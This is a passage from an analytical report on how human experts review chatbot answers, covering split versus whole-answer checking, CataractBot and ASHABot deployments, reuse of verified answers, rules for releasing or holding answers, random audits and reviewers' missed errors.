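In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared checking whole answers with checking single sentences. They hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions. Other physicians had written a third of the answers, GPT-4 a third and Llama 3.1 a third. For each answer, the raters assessed either the whole text or up to six sentences in turn, with the rest of the answer still in view. They judged whether each answer or sentence was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it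 mentioned the risks.

Checking sentence by sentence took 459.8 seconds per answer, compared with 239.3 for checking the answer as a whole. It also affected how often the physicians agreed. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce. The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

| Question | Whole answers | Single sentences |
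|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Checking smaller pieces therefore took longer and made the physicians' judgements more consistent only on correctness. More consistent judgements aren't necessarily more accurate, because several physicians can make the same mistake. The physicians also rated nearly all of the answers as correct, so the experiment had few errors for them to catch.

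Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole, but 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length for quality. Alternatively, raters who judged the whole answer may have noticed when something was missing.

Each physician rated all the chosen sentences in an answer, so the experiment didn't test dividing them among several people. If there were six sentences, each took about 77 seconds to rate. Six physicians working in parallel would then all finish in just over 3 minutes on average, assuming their times varied as much as in the earlier example, compared with 4 minutes for one physician judging the whole answer. But a physician rating only one sentence still has to read the rest for context, and combining the ratings also takes time, so the saving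 could easily disappear.

Rating three sentences gave nearly the same results as rating six, at about half the cost. This is useful for comparing the average quality of chatbots' answers. But it doesn't protect a patient waiting for an answer to be checked, because if one of the six sentences is wrong, a random choice of three will miss it half the time.

### Find, fix, verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that sent a writer's text to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and split the editing into stages. When workers could edit freely, about 30 percent of their results were poor. One worker corrected a single spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors, and another replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

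To prevent this, Bernstein and colleagues developed a method called Find-Fix-Verify:

1. Find: up to ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs work. A passage goes to the next stage if at least 20 percent of them have marked it.
2. Fix: three to five workers each rewrite the passage, and can't change anything else in the paragraph.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, and nobody can vote on their own.

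If the same workers found and fixed the errors, the lazy ones would always choose the easiest ones to fix. Separate stages also show which rewrites address the same problem, so voters can compare them.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the method on five texts with 49 errors. The workers found 33 and fixed 29, while Word's grammar checker found 15. Finding was the weak stage, and later workers couldn't correct what it missed because they saw only the marked passages. The four errors that workers found but didn't fix were all in passages with another error. Workers also lacked some subject knowledge. They didn't know that "GUI" stands for graphical user interface, so they couldn't tell that the author meant the plural.

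The voters did well in this test, considering that 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. They did less well when workers shortened texts, removing only 19 of the 37 ungrammatical suggestions among 126. Two workers also cut different parts of the same sentence, one a main phrase and the other a parenthesis. Each cut was reasonable individually, but the two didn't match.

Proofreading a paragraph took 2.8 minutes of work across the three stages, plus 17.6 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. These figures are medians for one worker at each stage. Finishing a whole paragraph took between 42 and 96 minutes, probably because every stage had to wait for several workers. For one 49-word paragraph, 77 workers fixed eight of the nine errors in 48 minutes, at a cost of $4.76.

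Waiting would be an even bigger problem with doctors, because each stage can start only when the previous one ends. If three experts at the eye hospital took 160 minutes each, a patient would wait eight hours for a corrected answer. Most answers would need only the first stage, since nobody would find fault with them. The Verify stage could still be useful on its own, because a coordinator at the eye hospital could at least confirm that the bot's final message matches what the doctor typed.

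### Tasks that take a few seconds

Crowd workers can be much faster if the task is very small. Huang and colleagues asked ten workers to separately type the destination city in a traveller's query, and the system accepted the first answer that two of them gave. This took 7.8 seconds on average. Accepting the first answer from any worker took 5.6 seconds, but the F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and missed cities, fell from 0.89 to 0.73. With five workers, waiting for two matching answers took 11.2 seconds.

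Some queries made sense only with the earlier conversation, so workers had about four times as much text to read. They answered these in 7.1 seconds, slightly faster than the short ones, but the F1 score was only 0.81. They may have skimmed the conversation to finish before the 20-second timer ran out. If so, the six-claim example is optimistic in assuming 15 seconds of background reading, because a hurried reviewer could skip some of it.

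In a live chat test, ten people sent 150 messages, and workers had to pick out any food or drink mentioned in them. The system took 41 seconds on average to get a matching answer, because almost 31 seconds passed before the first worker arrived. It got 84 percent of the messages right, and nearly half of the errors occurred because no answer came in time. About 14 workers took part per message, at 10 cents each, so each message cost roughly $1.45 in wages.

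This works because anyone who reads the message can see the name of the city or the dish. Two laypeople could easily agree on the wrong answer if the question were whether a diabetic patient should fast before surgery. But they could save an expert time by doing small jobs, such as comparing the dose in an answer with the dose in the hospital's leaflet, or finding the page of a judgment that a chatbot quotes.

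### A quick danger check first

When a service splits the check by urgency, the first reviewer judges only whether the answer could cause serious harm before the full check is finished. Suppose this takes 20 seconds on average and the chatbot sends 20 answers an hour. One reviewer would be busy for less than 7 minutes of each hour. If arrivals are random and review times are exponential, as in the earlier staffing example, patients would get a result after 22.5 seconds on average, including the wait for the reviewer.

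Doctors could then do the full 3-minute checks between other tasks or in the evening. The danger check adds 20 seconds of work per answer, compared with 110 seconds for the six-way split. The supervisors in the Boston trial of AMIE had a similar role.

However, reviewers may struggle to recognise danger in 20 seconds. An answer can be dangerous because it leaves out a warning, and the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' experiment agreed poorly on whether answers mentioned the risks. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might help. The eye hospital could write one for each common topic. Someone reviewing an answer about pain after surgery would then look for the symptoms that require an immediate call to the hospital.

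Patients also need to know how little the first check covers. The message could read, "A nurse has looked for anything dangerous in this answer and found nothing. Your doctor will check the details this evening." Patients who saw only a green tick would probably assume the whole answer had been verified.

### What the separate pieces can miss

Reviewers who each check one claim can approve every claim in an answer that still gives the reader bad advice. One reason is that the answer may omit relevant information. For example, a chatbot could cite four real court decisions in favour of tenants, describe them correctly and leave out a fifth that went against a tenant in the same position. Four reviewers who each checked one of the cited decisions would have no reason to object.

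Corrections to CataractBot's answers suggest that omissions are common, since most added information and few changed a fact. The exact share is unclear because Sachdeva and colleagues give percentages that seem to conflict.

They report that experts rejected 17.75 percent of the answers (319 of all 1,797), and elsewhere that experts corrected 18.06 percent (301 of the 1,666 that received a "Yes" or a "No").

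They also report that 76.08 percent of the corrections added information, which fits 229 out of 301. But their detailed analysis gives 65.85 percent for medical questions and 30.45 percent for logistical ones, and the overall share can't be higher than both. Those two percentages also don't match any whole number of corrections out of the 187 medical and 114 logistical ones. They do fit 135 out of 205 and 74 out of 243, and these totals are close to the 203 medical and 247 logistical answers that never received a "Yes", some of which nobody reviewed.

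If the percentages were calculated that way, experts added information in at least 209 of the 301 corrections (69 percent) and corrected a fact in only 21. Most corrections were additions even if the percentages were calculated differently.

About half of the additions replaced an "I don't know", and the other hundred or so filled gaps in real answers. In many of these gap cases, a reviewer checking a single claim would probably have approved it without noticing that anything was missing.

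Claims can also contradict each other, especially if different doctors check them. Doctors at the hospital differed on oily food after surgery, where the bot recommended a normal diet and one doctor advised against it. One doctor also approved the advice to wait ten days before washing one's hair, while another changed it to two weeks. If these last two had each checked part of the same answer, one might have approved washing after ten days and the other keeping water away from the eye for two weeks. The patient would then have seen both claims ticked and not known whether to wash their hair on the eleventh day.

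Bologna and colleagues warn that checking sentences one at a time may miss this kind of error, and they give doses as an example. If one sentence recommends a tablet in the morning and another recommends a tablet at night, only someone who reads both can see that the total is too high.

Finally, statements that are each true can still mislead when read together. Suppose a patient recovering from cataract surgery writes that their eye pain has been getting worse since yesterday. The chatbot replies that mild discomfort is common after the surgery, that most people recover without complications and that a painkiller can help with mild pain. All of this is true, but the patient may conclude that it's safe to stay at home, even though worsening pain is a reason to call the hospital.

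### Several supervisors and one reply

ASHABot, the health workers' chatbot, combines several people's replies to the same question. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in Rajasthan with 20 health workers and 15 supervisors. The supervisors were nurse-midwives with 18 months of training. The bot answered most questions from official guidelines without a human check and forwarded only the rest.

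CataractBot and ASHABot both use the BYOeB software, which normally relies on one expert per question. Because the nurse-midwives had less training than doctors, the designers wanted at least three of them to agree. An LLM compared the replies and picked the most common answer. If the vote was tied, the bot asked more supervisors.

The method rarely produced an answer. Over 107 days, the bot forwarded 264 questions and sent the 15 supervisors 6,915 prompts, or about 26 per question. Supervisors agreed to answer only 1,491 times, and each question received 2.28 replies on average. They reached a consensus on only 19 questions.

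Individual supervisors took nearly 31 hours on average to respond, and a consensus answer took almost 59 hours to reach the health worker. By then, the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere and often overlooked the reply. The four-hour limit in Jain's slides would prevent such long waits, but it wouldn't ensure that the supervisors reply.

The main obstacle seems to have been too few replies, since questions averaged fewer than three. Disagreement may also have contributed, because some questions probably got three or more replies that didn't match. The published figures don't separate the two causes.

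Interviews with ten of the supervisors help explain why so many prompts went unanswered. The bot offered them no pay or other reward, and some resented having to answer basic questions. Others were afraid of showing they didn't know something, so most of them ignored difficult questions and left no record. One supervisor sent 244 of the 788 replies, while three sent none.

Many questions also lacked necessary details. Health workers asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for the mother or the newborn. One supervisor didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because this depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk. Supervisors couldn't ask for the missing details through the bot, so adding more supervisors wouldn't have solved this problem. Supervisors generally preferred to answer in person.

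A few supervisors said they felt less responsible because the bot combined their replies with those of others. This might encourage nervous supervisors to take part, but it also means that none of them had to decide whether the final answer was right.

### When to divide a check

Splitting a check helps when the parts are independent and each takes much longer than reading the background. This is true of the court decisions in the tenant's case, and would be true of a tax question with several separate deductions. The reviewers also have to be available at about the same time. If they answer between operations, each additional reviewer makes a late verdict more likely.

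Splitting by subject may also be necessary for accuracy, because a patient coordinator can't judge a drug dose and the doctor may not know the arrival time. Splitting by urgency is the easiest way to give patients some protection quickly, because it needs only one person during the chat.

Someone still has to judge the answer as a whole. In the six-claim example, a seventh reviewer could spend a minute reading the whole answer while the others checked their claims, and then combine the results. This would raise the total work to 350 seconds, almost twice what a single reviewer would need. But it would add only about 2 seconds to the average wait, because the seventh reviewer would usually finish reading before the slowest of the other six was done.

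This reviewer should have the authority to change or reject an answer even if every claim in it is correct. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified reviewer remains responsible for the advice, and that person would be hard to identify if six people had each approved one sentence.

For short answers, one reviewer is usually better. A doctor who can confirm routine advice in 20 seconds would finish before several colleagues had read the question and combined their verdicts.

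## Reusing checked answers and deciding which new ones must wait

Even a 20-second check comes too late if the doctor is in surgery all afternoon. But patients often ask the same things, so a doctor can check the answer to a common question before the next person asks it. That person then doesn't have to wait for a doctor to be free or for the check itself. A pre-verified answer is one that an expert has checked for an earlier question and that the service reuses for a similar one.

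Reuse also shortens the wait for people with new questions, because reviewers have fewer answers to check. In the earlier staffing example, two reviewers received 20 answers an hour, and the average wait before a check was one minute. If pre-verified answers covered 8 of those 20 questions, the average wait for the other 12 would fall to about 18 seconds. In practice it would probably fall by less, since the remaining questions would be the unusual ones, which take longer to check.

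### CataractBot's nightly updates

At three every morning, CataractBot updates a document called "expert-FAQ" with corrections that the senior surgeon has picked from the evening's spreadsheet. The model is instructed to prefer this document over the hospital's others. If a doctor corrects an answer at noon, anyone who asks the same question before the next update can still get the old answer. This delay matters because many questions arrive on the day before surgery.

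During the 24-week deployment, the surgeon approved 205 of the 290 answers in the spreadsheet, about half of them without changes. The surgeon's edits mostly added information, and some replaced a date or a staff member's name with wording that suited every patient. A few changed the advice. When an attendant asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor advised waiting a month, but the surgeon shortened this to about three weeks for future patients.

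Experts marked 65.60 percent of the bot's answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62 percent in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing knowledge base. Users asked about 300 questions every four weeks, so a rise this large is unlikely to be chance. "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84 percent over the same period. If that means percentage points, the drop could account for about two fifths of the improvement.

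But the hospital had no comparison group using a chatbot without the updates. Later patients may have asked easier questions, or the experts may have become more lenient. One doctor in the earlier trial said, "I am mostly just saying yes", which could mean that the chatbot had improved or that the doctor was paying less attention. A fairer test would have the chatbot answer each question from the last four weeks twice, once from the original documents and once from the updated ones. Doctors could then rate the answers without knowing which documents were used.

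### Mistakes that spread

Reusing an answer also spreads any mistake in it. In the earlier trial, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and Ramjee and colleagues report that CataractBot gave it to three people before someone fixed it. A service should therefore record who received each stored answer, so it can send them corrections. It also needs a date for rechecking each answer, because details such as phone numbers and accepted insurers can change within months.

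Doctors' differing preferences caused a more persistent problem. After the doctors disagreed over hair washing, for example, the surgeon added the two-week answer to the knowledge base alongside the ten-day one. CataractBot then told some patients "10 days", some "2 weeks" and others "10-14 days". The doctors kept changing the answer to whatever they preferred, although the updates were supposed to save them this work.

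Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing the surgeon what the knowledge base already contains on a topic before anything new goes in. They also propose a separate section for each doctor, or standard answers with blanks for the number of days. Each doctor would fill in the blanks once, and patients would get the number their own doctor prefers.

### Approved answers and approved sources

CataractBot writes a new answer based on those in the expert-FAQ document instead of copying them. The new answer can leave out a condition or blend two pieces of advice, which is probably how "10-14 days" came about, so it starts out with a question mark and goes to a doctor like any other answer.

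The nightly updates made the first answer a patient received more likely to be right and spared experts some corrections. But even when an answer needed no correction, patients waited more than two and a half hours for someone to confirm it with a green tick.

A service can remove that wait only by sending the approved answer word for word. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a collection of answers that experts have approved repeatedly. The bot could reply with these immediately and send some before patients ask, for instance on the day before surgery.

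The questions that CataractBot suggests would be a good place to start reusing checked answers. The bot offers three with its welcome message and three more after each answer, and users tapped one in 736 of their 1,992 messages, or 37 percent. An LLM wrote these suggestions without consulting the knowledge base, partly to reveal gaps in it. If the bot suggested only questions with approved answers, more than a third of messages could get a verified reply at once, as long as people kept tapping as often. The software would not have to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

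### When two questions are similar enough

When people type their own questions, the system has to judge whether each one matches a question whose answer has already been checked. Accepting only exact repeats is safe but covers few questions. In an experiment with LLM agents described in *Many Steps into One* (2026), a store of verified answers that required an exact match could answer only 13 percent of queries in one step. A store of unverified answers was no more accurate than the model that had written them.

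Most systems instead turn each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare a new question with stored ones by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. If the score is above a threshold, the system reuses the matching answer from its store, which engineers call a semantic cache.

Two questions can be very similar and still need different answers. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether the stored answer meets every requirement of the new question. Suppose the stored question is "Can I wash my hair two weeks after surgery?" Adding "if my eye is still red" changes the answer needed but barely changes the similarity score. "Is shampoo OK after a fortnight?" means the same as the stored question but may score lower. If it does, no threshold can accept the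 shampoo question and reject the one about the red eye.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports that pairs of questions about company data that need different answers often have similarity scores above 0.95. The system it describes therefore runs further checks on similar questions, such as whether they concern the same entity, have the same intent and agree on negation. It also checks whether the stored answer is out of date. Its designers accept that it will miss some good matches, because it then produces a new answer. In a test with 200 questions, it reused the stored answer for 47 of 54 paraphrases and for none of the 146 questions that needed a different answer. A check on similarity alone would have accepted all 146. However, the designers built the test from 50 hand-picked examples, and real users may ask mismatched questions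 that nobody anticipated.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proposes having an LLM judge borderline cases in the background. If a question falls just short of the threshold, the user gets an ordinary answer without delay. The LLM then decides whether the vetted answer would have suited the question. If it would have, the next person who asks in similar words receives it. In simulations with recorded chat questions, this raised the share of requests that got a vetted answer from 8.2 to 19.4 percent. The simulations assumed a perfect judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the judge, it agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

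Even with a perfect judge, four fifths of the chat requests got no vetted answer. An eye hospital's patients probably repeat each other more than users of a general chatbot do, but their questions can be harder to match safely. Two patients may ask in identical words whether to take their blood thinner on the morning of surgery and need different advice. In such cases, a stored answer is safe only if the bot first asks about whatever would change it, such as the name of the medicine. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends stricter thresholds for some types of content than for others, so a hospital could set a stricter threshold for questions about drug doses than for questions about parking.

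### Which new answers can go out first

If no stored answer fits, the service can show a new one immediately and check it later, or hold it until a reviewer approves it. Where the law and the model provider's terms allow both, it can decide by comparing the expected harm of each. It should release the answer before review only if

p × a × H < W

Here p is the chance that the answer contains a serious error, a is the chance that the user acts before a correction arrives, H is the harm if the user acts on the error, and W is the harm from making the user wait. H and W must use the same scale, for example one where 1 is the inconvenience of waiting an afternoon.

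Suppose p is 5 percent, a is 40 percent and W is 1. If the answer concerns a drug dose and H is 100, the expected harm of releasing it is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2. This is more than the harm of waiting, so the service should hold the answer. If the answer is about washing one's hair and H is 10, the expected harm is only 0.2, and the service should release it. Holding and releasing are equally good when H is 50.

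The rule assumes that a correction protects everyone who hasn't acted yet. If 10 percent of those people never see it, the expected harm for the drug dose rises from 2 to 2.3. When review takes longer, more people act on a released answer before it is checked, and people whose answer is on hold wait longer, so both sides of the comparison change. A hospital whose doctors reply after three hours therefore can't use figures from a service with a doctor on duty.

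Nobody can measure H and W exactly. Doctors could sort common topics into a few levels of harm in advance, so the software doesn't have to guess how harmful a particular dosing error would be.

### Which answer to check first

Reviewers can use the same quantities to order the review queue. For an answer the user has already seen, the expected loss from another hour's delay is p × H multiplied by the chance that the user acts during that hour. For an answer on hold, the loss is another hour of waiting for the user. Dividing the loss by the checking time shows where a minute of the reviewer's work does the most good. The figures in this table are invented.

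| Answer | Cost of another hour's delay | Checking time | Cost per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye drops, already shown | 5% × 40% × 20 = 0.40 | 20 s | 1.20 |
| Blood pressure tablet, on hold | 0.90 | 3 min | 0.30 |
| Hair washing, already shown | 5% × 10% × 10 = 0.05 | 20 s | 0.15 |
| Yoga next week, already shown | 5% × 0% × 10 = 0 | 20 s | 0 |

The reviewer should check the eye drops first, although an hour's delay is worse for the tablet. That order delays the tablet by only 20 seconds, while the reverse order would delay the eye drops by 3 minutes. With these figures, the 3-minute delay is four times as bad as the 20-second one.

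The software has to update the order as time passes. The yoga answer moves up as the day of the class approaches, and an answer moves down once the user has acted on it, unless a correction could still limit the damage. On busy days, experts might never check the answers at the bottom, so the service also needs a maximum wait. This order would also stop experts from skipping questions specific to one patient, which they tended to do in Bangalore.

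### Estimating the chance of a serious error

A service can start estimating p from its own record of past checks. Experts rejected nearly one in five of CataractBot's answers, but that rate is too high to use as p, because many of the rejected answers were "I don't know" replies or had gaps that were probably harmless. The experts would have to mark which errors were serious, and could then calculate a separate rate for each topic.

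Showing that p is low enough takes a lot of data when the stakes are high. If a is 40 percent and W is 1, an answer with H = 100 should go out early only if p is below 2.5 percent, and 120 checked answers with no serious errors would barely rule out a higher rate. For H = 10, the limit is 25 percent, and about a dozen checked answers with no serious errors would be enough.

Past rates are also a poor guide to the particular answer in front of the user, so developers look for signs of trouble in the answer itself, such as low model confidence. They can ask the model how sure it is or look at the probabilities it assigned to the words it chose. Those probabilities partly reflect the wording, since a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each fairly unlikely. A stated "95 percent sure" is useful only if about 95 percent of such answers turn out to be right, which the service has to check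 against its reviewers' verdicts.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, tested this with 20 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, more agreement generally meant more correct answers. On medical exam questions, agreement was a very weak sign of correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79 percent of the time, and the smaller one 68 percent. Both were very small by current standards, and a leading model would do better, but asking any model again doesn't help much when it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

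A service that assumed full agreement meant an answer was almost certainly right would set p close to zero and release the answer however harmful a mistake could be. If p is actually 21 percent, as with the larger model, the expected harm of the answer about the drug dose is 8.4, more than eight times the harm of waiting.

### The automatic checker at AFAS

A third method is to have a separate program check the answer. At AFAS, a Dutch software company, a chatbot drafted replies to customers, and an employee had to check each one before sending it. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) describes an automatic checker that the company and the University of Groningen developed to speed this up.

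The researchers spent a day with the support staff to find out how they decide whether an answer is correct. They turned what they learned into rule-based features for scoring answers, using the company's internal documentation as the source of facts. The checker handles yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions.

It caught 55 percent of the completely untrue answers but gave another 18 percent its top score. It identified only 26 percent of the completely true answers. The test set was small, so these percentages are rough.

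With error rates like these, a top score is a poor reason to skip the human check. If 100 of 1,000 answers were completely untrue and the other 900 completely true, the checker would give its top score to 18 of the untrue answers and 234 of the true ones. About 7 percent of the top-scoring answers would be wrong, compared with 10 percent of all answers. In the two cases above, the service would still hold the answer with H = 100 and release the one with H = 10.

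The checker looks more useful for rejecting bad drafts before an employee spends time on them. In the university's news report, *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*, Fransen (2026) notes that wrong answers are often easier to spot than correct ones, because an answer can look right and still miss an important nuance. Fransen also reports an estimate that the system could save up to 15,000 working hours a year, equivalent to eight or nine full-time jobs. The actual saving would depend partly on how many good drafts the system rejects, since an employee would have to handle those questions as well.

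### Sending fewer answers when experts are busy

So far, W has included only the wait of the person who asked, but every answer sent for review also delays the people behind it in the queue. With two reviewers and 20 questions an hour, one more question adds about 3.7 minutes of waiting in total, including 1 minute for the person who asked it. At 36 questions an hour, which the reviewers can just keep up with, one more question adds almost two and a half hours, with 13 minutes for the person who asked it and the rest spread across the others.

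Saketos and colleagues include this cost in their rule. Their system sends an answer to an expert if

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the review + cost of the extra waiting it causes

This resembles the release rule with *a* set to 100 percent, because in their system nobody reviews an answer after its release, so no correction arrives. As the queue grows, the right-hand side rises and the system sends only the less reliable answers for review. When the queue is full, every new answer goes straight to the user, however doubtful.

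In the main experiments, the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a review, not counting the penalty for waiting. With those settings, the best policy never sends an answer to the experts if it has more than about a 69 percent chance of being right, even when the experts are idle. This might suit a service that recommends films. A hospital would have to set the penalty for an error far higher, vary it by question, which the model doesn't do, and give people a phone number to call when the queue is full.

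The experiments used simulated experts who were always right. Treating agreement between samples as an accurate measure of reliability worked fairly well for mathematics, but on the medical questions it led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from the experts' verdicts.

### Confident errors that nobody reviews

A service that learns from expert verdicts gets no information about the answers it doesn't send to the experts. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time on some topic. There is about a one-in-three chance that the first three answers the experts check are all correct. A naive system would then estimate the model's accuracy on that topic at 100 percent and stop sending those answers for review. With no further verdicts, it couldn't correct the estimate, even though 30 percent of the answers are wrong.

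Saketos and colleagues avoid this by initially assuming that the model is always wrong, until evidence shows otherwise. Their algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as the experts confirm more answers. With the settings in their main experiments, the model would need up to 39 correct answers in a row at a given confidence level before the algorithm released answers at that level even with no queue.

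But the algorithm assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same. Once it releases nearly all the answers at some confidence level, it gets hardly any new verdicts on them. If the hospital changes its advice on eye drops, or the chatbot's operator switches to a new model, confident answers may become wrong without any reviewer seeing one.

Random audits can reveal such errors. An expert checks a small share of the released answers, chosen at random regardless of their score. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week and its software releases 800 of them without review. If 2 percent of those contain a serious error, 16 people a week receive one. An audit of 40 randomly chosen answers has a 55 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors. After eight weeks, the experts will have found about six, enough to estimate that the true rate is between 1 and 4 percent.

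At 3 minutes per answer, the audit takes an expert two hours a week. Nobody is waiting for the results, so the expert can do it when work is slow. The audit protects few users directly, because it covers only 5 percent of the released answers and usually comes after people have acted on them. Its main use is to correct the value of p in the release rule. When it finds a serious error, staff can also search for similar answers and contact the people who received them.

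The service can audit risky topics more heavily, provided it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error rate. If experts check one in five answers about doses and one in 50 about parking, each dose error counts as five and each parking error as 50. The audit should also include pre-verified answers, because the stored text may be out of date or the software may have matched it to the wrong question. After the model changes, earlier verdicts on new answers no longer apply, so the service should audit far more new answers until it has a new estimate of the error rate.

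## Whether hurried reviewers catch errors

An audit, like any other check, counts only the errors that the reviewer notices. A green tick shows that a doctor approved an answer, but not that the doctor would have rejected a wrong one.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells wrong answers from correct ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers the reviewer rejects. A doctor who taps "Yes" on every answer completes every review but has a detection rate of zero.

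Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors corrects 30 and marks the other 20 as correct. If all the corrections are right, the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent.

Users may trust those 20 more than they would have trusted an unlabelled answer. If 40 percent of users act on a wrong answer without a tick, the original 50 errors mislead 20 people. If everyone acts on a ticked answer, the 20 that slipped through also mislead 20 people. Review reduces that number only if

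(1 − d) × t < u

A tick that marks an answer as checked can make users more likely to act on the errors a reviewer misses. In Lavnikevich's experiments, people believed about two thirds of the answers from a simulated AI. If the same share of users would act on a wrong answer without a tick, and all of them would act on one with a tick, the reviewer has to catch more than a third of the errors before fewer users act on wrong answers. Even below that rate, the tick helps people who would otherwise have ignored a correct answer.

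A reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more answers. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, therefore measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) separately from strictness (the criterion). Suppose the reviewer above rejects 4 percent of the 950 correct answers, or 38. A stricter colleague catches 80 percent of the errors but rejects 20 percent of the correct answers, or 190. At the 1.59 minutes that a correction took in Bangalore, the first reviewer would spend about an hour on needless corrections and the second about five. Such corrections can also make answers worse, as reviewers' edits did to g-AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of 60 scenarios.

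### Four planted errors

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed. Researchers can find out by planting some. In 2025, the journal npj Digital Medicine published a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

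- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the message but left the error in. A service that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as careful.

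In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. They therefore caught about a third, roughly the break-even point in the calculation above. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, reviewers like these would approve about 33 of the 50. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors described the drafts as trustworthy.

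Biro and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. That is plausible, but every doctor had a draft for every message, so the results don't show how often doctors writing their own replies would have missed the same warning signs. The doctors also knew that no patient would receive what they sent. Neither account mentions a time limit, so hurry may not have contributed to the missed warning signs.

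The ketoacidosis draft is the most worrying of the four, because only five doctors noticed what was wrong with it. Its general advice about stomach viruses could have been good for another child. To see the problem, the doctor had to go back to the patient's message and think of a diagnosis the draft didn't mention.

### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

Reviewed drafts did much better in a study at the Hyderabad and Jaipur branches of the hospital group that uses CataractBot. In June and July 2025, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a draft from GPT-4o, and one typed instructions for the AI to revise the draft. Other doctors in the group then rated the 432 answers without knowing which method had produced them,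 and each answer received two ratings.

| | Writing from scratch | Editing a draft | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Mean time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Mean length, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Both ways of using a draft produced answers that raters considered more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Doctors who wrote from scratch worried about forgetting something, and their answers were about a quarter as long. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that raters often judge AI-drafted replies to be at least as good as clinicians' own.

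Editing saved 24 seconds per answer, but only because the doctors accepted most drafts unchanged. When they changed one, they took about as long as when they wrote from scratch. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted unchanged, which is close to the CataractBot doctor's guess. These drafts were about 60 words long, which takes some 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves roughly six seconds to read the question and decide, which is enough time to recognise a familiar mistake but not to look anything up.

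The doctors recognised some of the errors. A doctor corrected the claim in one draft that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. Another draft contained an instruction to fast for six hours. That is right for a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two hours.

The doctors also let through advice they disagreed with. One doctor tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another felt that the drafts could change how doctors think. For at least 17 questions, the doctor instructing the AI changed the draft while the one editing by hand accepted it. Some changes were surely matters of taste, but the gap suggests that acceptance depended partly on how awkward the draft was to change.

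The evidence of automation bias here comes from the doctors' own accounts. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so the study gives no detection rate. The raters may also have preferred longer answers, and the sample was small, with nine doctors from one hospital group. But the study usefully balances the planted-error study, because reviewers can overlook mistakes in a draft and still send patients something better than they would have written themselves.

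### Working against the clock

Researchers have to impose time pressure to measure its effects. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked laypeople to choose medicines for sick aliens by following written rules. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and explained why, but was sometimes wrong. In the second of two experiments, some of the 316 participants saw two countdown timers and others saw none. Some got the recommendation immediately, and others got it only after giving their own answer.

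| | Wrong advice followed | Time per puzzle | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 s | 77% |
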